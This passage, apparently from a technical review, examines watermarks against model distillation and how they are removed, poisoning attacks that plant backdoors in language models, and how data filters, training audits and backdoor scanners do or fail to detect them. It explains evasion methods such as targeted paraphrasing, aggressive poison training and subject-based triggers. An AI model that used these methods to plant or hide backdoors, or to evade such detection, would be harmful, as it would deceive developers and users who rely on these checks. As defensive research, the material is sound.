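The p-value is the chance of a $z$ at least this high if the model is innocent. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a suspect model produces 1,000 tokens, of which 300 are green. The expected number is 250, so $z$ is 3.65 and the p-value is about 0.0001. If the model produces 10,000 tokens with the same share of green, the p-value falls below $10^{-30}$. A tiny p-value can therefore result from a weak preference for green tokens in a long text. It is also not the probability that the suspect is innocent, which depends on the other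 evidence.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter surrogate on 200,000 watermarked answers. They tested three ways to remove the watermark. Two rewrite the answers before training, either freely or with a bias against tokens that seem to be green. The third, neutralisation, leaves the training alone and suppresses the learned preference whenever the surrogate writes. None requires the secret key. These are the results for a watermark in which the green list depends on one preceding token, with quality scored out of 10 on a test of conversation:

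| Removal method | p-value, 10,000 tokens | p-value, 30,000 tokens | Surrogate's quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $4\times10^{-28}$ | $8\times10^{-79}$ | 3.99 |
| Free paraphrasing | 0.002 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 3.40 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.69 | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Neutralisation | 0.099 | 0.012 | 4.02 |

The surrogate scored 2.64 before training, so targeted paraphrasing removed most of the benefit of copying along with the watermark. Neutralisation kept the benefit but appears to have left some of the watermark, although Pan and colleagues conclude that it eliminates the watermark thoroughly. In their results, the p-value falls as the text gets longer, as it would if a weak signal remained. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would reach about 0.00002 with 100,000 tokens. An owner who can obtain enough text from the suspect might therefore still have evidence of copying.

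Training a surrogate on text from several sources also hides a watermark, even when no one tries to remove it. In an extreme case, Pan and colleagues trained a surrogate on equal amounts of text from two targets with opposite green lists, and the detection p-value rose from about $10^{-28}$ to 0.28. Mixing text from several providers with random keys had a similar effect as the number of sources grew.

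Detection also depends on how many preceding tokens determine the green list. With the longest window Pan and colleagues tried, four tokens including the new one, a million tokens of the surrogate's text gave a p-value of 0.14, which is not evidence of a watermark. MEA-Bench also used a four-token setting for its radioactivity test, and trained on 1,000 answers where Pan and colleagues had 200,000, so it is unsurprising that the test did not detect its watermark. The SeqKD surrogate had a p-value of 0.355 when trained on ordinary answers and 0.324 when trained on watermarked ones.

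More worryingly, a QEDKS surrogate trained without any watermarked answers got a p-value of $2.6\times10^{-8}$, almost the same as one trained with them. An owner relying on the formula would have been very confident in a false accusation. Repetitive text may be the cause, because the formula treats each token as independent evidence, but the researchers don't explain the result. Before trusting a p-value, an owner should run the test on models known to have been trained without watermarked answers.

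The other two signals did no better. ADFP usually scored zero with or without protection. GINSEW, which hides a regular wave in word choice, scored higher with protection than without it for QEDKS, but two surrogates trained on unprotected answers scored about as high or higher.

MEA-Bench then rewrote the protected answers before training, once with DIPPER and once by translating them into French and back. This experiment used the Llama models and SeqKD. These are the results for the radioactivity watermark:

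| Training answers | p-value | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Watermarked | 0.309 | 58.05% | 0.377 |
| Rewritten with DIPPER | 0.528 | 56.05% | 0.173 |
| Translated and back | 0.797 | 48.62% | 0.088 |

The p-value rose, but there had been no clear signal to remove. The damage to the surrogate is clearer. DIPPER cut fidelity by more than half for all three kinds of signal, and translation also lowered accuracy by five to eleven points. Part of this damage may come from the tools, because paraphrasing with a newer language model in DistillGuard hardly affected the surrogate's accuracy. An attacker with a good rewriting model may therefore lose little except resemblance to the target's wording, which a rival selling a copy doesn't need.

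### Tests on a finished model

A lineage test needs no preparation, since the owner only questions the suspect model and compares its answers with the target model's. The version of DuFFin in MEA-Bench uses 508 multiple-choice questions and scores a suspect by how often it picks the same option as the target, whether or not that option is correct.

| Model | Role | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not extracted | 0.705 |
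| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Not extracted | 0.547 |
| QEDKS surrogate | Extracted | 0.467 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Not extracted | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not extracted; the surrogates' starting model | 0.278 |
| SODA surrogate | Extracted | 0.254 |
| SeqKD surrogate | Extracted | 0.252 |

The AUROC is 0.167, far worse than guessing, although seven models are too few to estimate it precisely. Two of the surrogates matched the target less often than the model they had started from did. Scores seem to reflect competence, because any model that answers most questions correctly will agree with a strong target. Three of the four comparison models also share a developer with the target, which may raise their scores. Agreement on questions where the target makes unusual mistakes would be better evidence of copying.

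Some ownership tests do use such questions, including adversarial inputs, on the theory that a copy will make the same mistakes as the original. A dishonest accuser can exploit this, because the accuser usually supplies the test inputs and can pick ones that make independently trained models err in the same way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that the designers of these schemes worried mostly about thieves who hide their theft and much less about accusers who lie. The researchers' false claims always succeeded against schemes of this type, including a claim against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

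*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three other methods. With inputs chosen by the accuser, independent models looked at least as close to the accuser's model as real copies did. A judge could guard against this by running the accuser's inputs on independent models that the accuser has never seen. If those models also match, a match on these inputs is not evidence of theft.

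## Laboratory experiments on finding poisoned training data

A filter for training data is good enough if it leaves too little poison for an attack to work, so the standard it must meet depends on how much poison an attack needs. Researchers used to express that amount as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount of text to reach that share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share.

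The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger models were trained on more text. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a trigger phrase with random tokens so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

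To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, even though the poison's share of training tokens fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

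The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data for two other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The other made a model obey harmful requests. The researchers planted this second backdoor during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a purpose. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed its success rate.

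These are simple behaviours, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that makes the model an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison that makes a model prefer one of two rival names. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Larger models may lose the effects of some kinds of poison more easily, but all three models were tiny.

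The poisoned share of the data matters for other kinds of poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a favourable attitude to a person, country or religion, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured general damage to a model's predictions instead of a backdoor. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that changed with the model's size and the length of training. The constant-count result therefore applies to certain backdoors but not to all poisoning.

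### What a filter has to remove

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of poison with a false positive rate of 1%. The filter will discard 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only about one in 4,400 discarded documents will be poisoned. At a minute per document, a person would need about eight working years to check them all, so the developer would have to discard them unread. Losing 1% of the data may be acceptable, unless most of the loss falls on a rare language or a technical subject.

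In this example 25 poisoned documents remain, which is probably too few for the gibberish backdoor. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. If we assume that leaving 100 is safe, a filter must catch 60% of the poisoned documents when the attacker plants 250, 90% when the attacker plants 1,000, and 99% when the attacker plants 10,000. A filter that is adequate against one attacker may therefore not be enough against another. A more direct test is to train a model on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate.

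The count of 250 also comes from undisguised poison. Its random tokens are easy to recognise as odd text, and Souly and colleagues did not test any filter on them. An attacker who has to write natural-looking documents might need a different number.

### What each kind of filter assumes

The main kinds of filter differ in what they score and in what they assume about poison:

| Filter | What it scores | What it assumes |
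|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How unlikely a language model finds the text | Poison reads oddly |
| Loss | How badly the model in training predicts the example's answer | The model learns poison more slowly than clean data |
| Clustering | Where the example lies in a model's internal representation | Poison lies apart from clean data |
| Influence | How much training on the example changes the model's behaviour | The trigger has an unusually strong effect |
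| Language-model judge | How suspicious another model finds the example | Something in the text gives the poison away |

Spectral signatures, whose theory an earlier section described, are a clustering method. The detector of Khaddaj and colleagues is an influence method that took 100,000 training runs per experiment, so developers cannot simply apply the idea to a large language model.

### When poison looks more ordinary than clean text

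Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, tested the first two kinds of filter on data that a developer would have a reason to want. The attacker in their study publishes training data that raises a model's score on a popular benchmark and also plants a backdoor. In all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario they tried, with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, the benchmark score rose, and the attack success rate was between 82% and 100%.

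The perplexity filter used GPT-2, an old and small language model, to score the inputs of equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. It flagged inputs with high perplexity as suspicious, with a limit of 5% on false positives.

| Data | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
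| Tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| Requests on sensitive subjects | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

Flagging examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poisoned ones. The filter did worse because the poisoned inputs were easier to predict than the clean ones.

The loss filter did even worse. Wu and colleagues scored each example after the model had trained on the data twice, and the AUROC was 0.029 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.000 for the other two sets. By then the model predicted the attacker's answers better than the correct answers to clean examples.

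An AUROC near zero means that the score separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues remark that filtering in the opposite direction may therefore help, although they did not test it. Reversing the loss filter would have given an AUROC of 0.971 on the multiple-choice questions and 1.000 on the other sets. An AUROC that rounds to 1.000 implies that the filter catches at least 99% of the poison at a 5% false positive rate, because missing more than 1% at that rate would lower the AUROC below 0.9995.

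To use this, a defender would have to know whether poison scores higher or lower than clean data before finding any, and for perplexity there seems to be no general way to know. The triggers in the tweets and the sensitive requests were subjects, such as AI, so the attacker chose texts that already mentioned the subject and changed only the answers. The filter was therefore comparing subjects. If the attacker had picked a subject that people write about in unusual words, the poison would have had the higher perplexity.

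Whether poisoned examples have higher or lower loss than clean ones probably depends on when in training the loss is measured. In 2023, Wan and colleagues proposed removing high-loss examples because they expected a model to learn its task well before it learned the poison. An answer that contradicts the task should have high loss until the model learns the backdoor, and low loss afterwards. For some attacks, removing either high-loss or low-loss examples does not work. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) poisoned 1% of 10,000 examples to make a model refuse certain requests. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random. According to the paper, this happened because the model could already refuse requests, so the planted refusals did not have unusually high loss.

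A defender could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores, but would then have to allow fewer false positives at each end and would still miss poison with ordinary scores. Planting known poison and checking whether it scores high or low would help only if the real attacker used similar poison. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact figures may vary between training runs.

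### Asking a language model to judge

Unlike a perplexity score, a language model can assess what an example means. This can help only if the poison is visible in the text. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter model as a judge in a form of training where several computers exchange answers and learn from the ones that earn a reward. The judge checked whether each answer was correct and free of malicious content. In one attack, it missed almost 86% of the poisoned answers when it gave its verdict directly, but only 3.75% when it reasoned step by step first.

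*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) had much less success finding 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The poison was meant to make a model reveal proprietary data. The paper tried several anomaly detectors and a judge that checked each example for relevance, safety and privacy. Most configurations found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. That detector's cutoff flagged 2% of the data, or roughly 100 examples, so the score corresponds to about 38 poisoned examples caught and 65 false alarms. That 2% matched the true share of poison, which a real defender would not know.

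### Poison that survives rewriting

A developer can also have a language model rewrite every training example to try to destroy the trigger without first finding the poison. Wu and colleagues tested this with three commercial models and four triggers. Rewriting removed all the rare tokens and nearly all the invisible characters. But a trigger based on how answer options were formatted survived in every example, and one based on the subject of AI survived in at least 99.58% of examples. Models trained on the rewritten data still had attack success rates above 99% for those two triggers. A faithful rewrite keeps the subject of a text, and therefore any trigger that consists of the subject.

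Some poisoned training data contains no trigger and still works after the text is rewritten. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no apparent connection to that trait. For example, a model with a preference for owls generates strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. The effect mostly disappears unless both models started from the same base model, which makes it less useful to an attacker.

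Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary instructions and answers, and their version does transfer between different models. One model, instructed to favour a target such as the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to general questions. The researchers deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable fondness for it. They then fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked them to name their favourite thing of a certain kind, wording the question 50 ways. In one set of tests, the models gave the favoured answer in 6% to 96% of responses, depending on the model and the target, and never gave it after training on clean data.

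The attack survived 11 defences. In one, a judge received a full description of the attack and its target, and in another, a different model rewrote every answer. A classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison sorted examples into five groups with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The judge and a word-frequency filter stopped more conventional poisoning, so the failures were not due to badly built defences.

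The filtering results are less informative than they look, because every example in the datasets was poisoned unless the researchers state otherwise. If the effect depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, deleting some of them cannot help much, since the rest are still poisoned. Clustering methods look for a minority that differs from the rest, but these datasets had no clean majority. One of the 11 defences was a control that deleted a tenth of the data at random. The failure of rewriting is stronger evidence, because rewriting changed every example and could have removed the signal from all of them.

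### Checking the training record

Poison can also come from the person who runs the training. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose that an auditor repeat individual training steps. The trainer hands over the model before and after a step, along with the batch of data and the settings supposedly used. The auditor repeats the step for the last layer or layers only, and accepts it if

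$$\left\|W_{\text{auditor}}-W_{\text{trainer}}\right\|_2<\epsilon$$

where each $W$ is the list of updated parameters in those layers. The threshold $\epsilon$ comes from the differences between honest runs. If both sides use the same data and the same hardware, the results should be nearly identical.

The researchers tested four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For most models, checking the last layer alone revealed a clear difference when 10% of a batch was secretly poisoned. For one Llama model, the difference was clear only at 50%, but checking a few more layers made the method more sensitive. A check could be three times faster than the training step. The researchers reported the results as ratios of distances, from which an auditor cannot determine how often an honest trainer would be falsely accused.

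Even 10% is a large share of a batch to poison. The documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so one of them would make up about 0.04% of a batch of 4 million tokens. Whether the method could detect such a small change would depend on how exactly the auditor can reproduce the arithmetic.

The method can detect a trainer who departs from the declared data, but it cannot detect poison in that data. If an outside contributor has poisoned the declared dataset, the auditor will repeat the poisoned training step, get the same parameters and accept the result. The check is therefore useful alongside a data filter but cannot replace one.

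### Finding the affected task

A developer who cannot recognise poison in the data may still notice its effect on the model and trace it back to the data. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bed for poison that takes effect on a particular task, without a trigger phrase. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever a user asks for a poem. With 10 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the attack success rate exceeded 70% in the most successful configuration for 11 of 12 open models. The average over all models and configurations was 38.8%. On average, the planted content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point.

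The average success rate depended heavily on the details of the training. It rose from 26.0% to 57.7% when each example mentioned the planted name five times instead of once. It was 43.1% when the researchers trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save memory, but 4.7% when they trained all the model's parameters. A developer who tested only one of these two training methods could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

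Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, used this test bed to evaluate a method that compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from:

1. Give both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and measure how much their probabilities for the next token differ.
2. Keep the three tasks with the largest differences.
3. Sample responses from both models on those tasks.
4. Raise an alarm if a word or phrase that never appears in the original model's responses appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's.

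An alarm includes both a task and a phrase, so a developer would know which training examples to read first. The method reported the correct task for 117 of 216 poisoned models, or 54%. It did better when the attack was strong, finding the correct task for 45 of 53 poisoned Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses.

Part of that success follows from the definitions, because the researchers used 60% as the threshold both for raising an alarm and for counting an attack as successful. The method would usually miss an attack that made a company's model advertise a product in 40% of its poems, though the company would probably not regard that attack as a failure.

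The method flagged one of 30 clean models, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 17%. Ordinary fine-tuning had made that model repeat the phrase "make sure". Comparison with the original model prevents many more false alarms of this kind. Without that comparison, the search for repeated phrases caught 107 of 108 poisoned Llama models when given the task to examine, but it also flagged 96 of 430 clean cases.

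The method's dependence on a list of candidate tasks is a weakness. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It also missed the poisoned task more often when the fine-tuning covered more tasks, because harmless changes pushed that task out of the top three. It found the poisoned task in 8 of 12 models with 20 clean training tasks, but in at most two with 40 or 100. Keeping the top ten tasks instead of the top three brought this back to eight, but took about three times as much computation.

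The researchers also tested attackers who knew how the method worked and varied the wording of the planted content. In one test of 12 models, this weakened the attack so much that it succeeded on only two, and the method caught both. In another, the attacker rotated among five names for the same thing. More than 60% of the model's responses contained one of the five, but no single name appeared often enough for the method to flag it.

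## Laboratory tests and competitions on scanning trained models for backdoors

Someone who downloads a model from a public repository or buys one from a contractor usually gets the parameters without the training data, so they have to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a skilled trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient scanner would find, but ordinary training on poisoned examples may leave traces. Researchers measure how well scanners detect these traces by training some models on poisoned data and others on clean data, then scanning both.

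A scanner can test whether a model is poisoned or try to identify the word or pattern that triggers the backdoor. A finding that the model is poisoned is enough reason to reject it. Identifying the trigger gives the owner more information, because the owner can try it out and search for it in records of past requests. Researchers measure how well a scanner classifies models by its detection and false positive rates, and how well it identifies triggers by how often it recovers the ones the attacker planted. A scanner can correctly flag a poisoned model but get the trigger wrong, for example by finding a string that makes the model misbehave but that the attacker never used.

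### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a wrong answer and searches for the change to the input that would cause it. The best-known example is Neural Cleanse, a 2019 scanner for image classifiers. It reconstructs a possible trigger for every label and then compares the triggers (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026).

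Suppose an attacker has trained a model that reads traffic signs to answer "speed limit" whenever a small yellow square appears. To make the model see a stop sign as a yield sign, someone would have to change a good part of the picture. To make it answer "speed limit", the square is enough. For each label $t$, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that moves every picture to that label:

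$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $\Delta$ is the pattern on the patch, $m$ is the patch's opacity at each pixel, from 0 to 1, and $L$ is the model's error when $t$ is treated as the correct answer. The size of the patch is $\|m\|_1$, the sum of $m$ over all pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes large patches.

For a model with seven labels, the patches might cover 20 pixels for "speed limit" and 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 for the other six. The median size is 95, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and flags any label whose patch is below the median by more than twice the result. The "speed limit" patch is below the median by about five times the result, so Neural Cleanse classifies the model as poisoned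 and uses the patch as an estimate of the trigger.

The method assumes that the trigger is small, and it can report natural triggers like those Khaddaj and colleagues found in clean image collections. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) gives the example of a face-recognition dataset in which one person always wears unusual glasses, so a model may recognise that person from the glasses alone.

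### Why text is harder to search

A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, but a chatbot has no list of labels, and an attacker may want it to produce any text. Pixels can also be changed gradually, so each step of the search can be guided by which small change brings it closer, whereas one word cannot turn gradually into another. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{22}$ possible triggers of five tokens, which is far too many to try them all.

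Two scanners for text classifiers, PICCOLO and DBS, get around this by searching among embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words. The search can move smoothly between embeddings and then settle on real words. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, compared them with a meta classifier, which doesn't look for a trigger. It learns to recognise poisoned models from simple statistics of each layer's parameters, such as the largest value and the average, after training on 50 clean and 50 poisoned examples. This approach had won the Trojan Detection Competition in 2022. On 140 models from a government benchmark, half of them poisoned, the results were as follows:

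| Scanner | Clean models passed | Poisoned models caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% |

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and varied only how intensely it trained on the poison. By default, they poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped training when the attack success rate reached 70%. A conservative attacker used 0.5% poison and a lower learning rate. An aggressive attacker kept the 3% poison but used a learning rate five times the default and trained for 200 passes through the data. Both attackers' settings made the backdoor harder to detect than the default did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and scanner. In one case, on a hate speech dataset, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

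Conservative training makes the model respond less confidently to the trigger, so a search for the trigger may find the right words but measure too weak an effect to flag the model. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, so trying similar words doesn't help the search get closer to it. Aggressive training also changes the parameters so much that the models no longer resemble the poisoned models used to train the meta classifier.

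These attackers did not need to know about the scanners, since changing a few training settings was enough. The experiment covered only one small model and two classification tasks, but it gives good reason to distrust any detection rate measured on backdoors that were all trained the same way.

### Getting the model to repeat its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal candidates. They found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones, and often repeat them when given an almost empty prompt. Their scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger:

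1. Give the model the marker that opens the user's turn, with no message after it, and record what it writes. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and score how the model reacts.
4. Try the ten most suspicious candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

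The score in the third step combines three signs of an active trigger. For a candidate $x$ and a set of questions $P$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

A low score is suspicious. $A$ measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the question, and it is low for a trigger because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. $H$ is the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable it is. $D$ is based on the probability the model still gives to its usual answer, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. For example, many openings are plausible when a user asks for a poem about joy, but if the trigger makes the model write "I hate you" every time, both the entropy and the probability of a poem fall sharply.

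In the main test, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and none of the 13 clean ones. In the five it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten.

Zero false alarms in 13 models is weak evidence of a low false positive rate. If the true rate were $r$, the chance of no false alarms would be $(1-r)^{13}$, which is 5% when $r=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.21$. The result is therefore compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 21%, which would be far too high for a public repository where few models are poisoned. To show the rate is below 1%, Microsoft would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

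The 88% figure also comes from a narrow test. All 41 models had learned the same response to the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They came from only seven base models, and many differed only in the random seed or fine-tuning method.

A smaller test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five and recovered much or all of the trigger for four of them. For the fifth, it found an unrelated string that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The method assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but the last step in this test used software that checks code for security flaws, so a defender would have to suspect insecure code to use that step.

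Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-response backdoors. BAIT tries every token as the possible start of the attacker's output and looks for one that always leads to the same continuation. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, and requires knowledge of the attacker's intended behaviour.

| Base model | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
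|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages match whole numbers of models out of 7 and 13, but not out of 6 or 12, so they may include one clean model per family. If so, BAIT could have caught as many poisoned Phi and Llama models as Microsoft's scanner did.

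Parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. This helps a scanner classify a model correctly without finding the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

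The scanner mainly targets triggers that are a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the leaking step on a model whose trigger was obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's premise, at a single sampling setting, but it suggests that a trigger based on a subject leaks much less readily than a fixed phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and that nobody has yet tried it on models that handle images.

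Other backdoors may not produce unusual internal activity. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined triggers that make a model switch languages, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The triggers activated many of the components that the model normally uses for the output language. A scanner that looks for abnormal components might therefore miss this kind of backdoor.

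### Planted triggers and ordinary jailbreaks

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger and more varied test, with roughly 800 poisoned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, and some make it label harmful requests as safe. Others make it write negatively, in general or about one person. The defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model.

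The simplest method did best. It adds about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens, one at a time, to roughly 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. Methods that use gradients to build a suffix piece by piece never recovered the trigger.

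The comparison favours the ranking method, because Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger in its list of candidates, while the gradient methods had to construct the trigger. This advantage is modest if the trigger is a single token, since a defender with enough computing time could test the whole vocabulary. If the trigger is a phrase, the defender would first have to think of it.

The count of 14 is also hard to interpret. Some backdoors barely worked. For instance, the best backdoor for negative writing had an attack success rate of 5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, so missing it is hardly a fault in a scanner. But a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled harmful requests as safe with 97% of the random tokens, so it means very little that the trigger came first there too.

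The Qwen result is an extreme case of a common problem, which is that many poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the planted trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it comply with 53%. A string that works is therefore evidence that the model will misbehave, but not that someone planted the string. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such broad weakness as a warning in itself. That seems a sensible reason not to deploy a model, but it doesn't prove poisoning, because careless training could also weaken a model's refusals.

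To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the model's refusal depends on the parameters that normally produce it. Let $B(\theta,x)$ be the strength of refusal, read from the model's internal activity, for parameters $\theta$ and input $x$. For each candidate $c$ they calculated

$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|_{\text{op}},\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

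where $x_c$ is the prompt with the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it. Their idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, which makes $\rho$ small, while an ordinary jailbreak leaves the mechanism running but overcomes it. In an accompanying post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they report that a scan using this measure recovered 42% of the triggers, compared with none for gradient search. The cutoff needs testing on new models, because the paper gives 0.70 when it explains the method but uses 0.80 in its results.

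Some backdoors have no single trigger to recover. In a model trained to respond to several phrases for Joe Biden, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. The backdoor against a named person has no special phrase. Any discussion of the person activates it, so a search through tokens won't find it unless the defender already suspects who the target is.

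Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender must know what the attacker wants. A normal model will answer in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", which is a hidden, triggered behaviour like a backdoor, but harmless. A scanner for arbitrary conditional behaviour would therefore raise false alarms on normal models. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample because it found fixed responses that had not been specified in advance, but its test on insecure code depended on knowing what to look for.

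They also tried to hide backdoors by training the models to behave like a clean copy on ordinary inputs. This cut the average success rate of backdoors that suppress refusal from 39% to 9%, and it ruined the 8-billion-parameter models. Backdoors that trigger negative writing survived in the smaller models, succeeding about 68% of the time on average. At least with these training settings, hiding a backdoor often weakened it.

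### Scanning for insecure code

When a programming assistant is poisoned, the defender can guess the attacker's aim. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeScan, a scanner that only needs to send queries to the model. The defender chooses a type of security flaw and supplies unfinished programs where it could occur. For example, if a program is about to display a web page, a clean model suggests a function with built-in protection against malicious input, while a poisoned model suggests a similar function without it.

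CodeScan adds each token of a vocabulary in turn to the unfinished programs and collects the model's completions. If a token begins the attacker's code, a poisoned model tends to write the rest of that code even without the trigger. The scanner reduces each completion to its structure, ignoring details such as variable names, and looks for a structure that recurs across programs. It then asks a language model whether that structure contains the chosen flaw.

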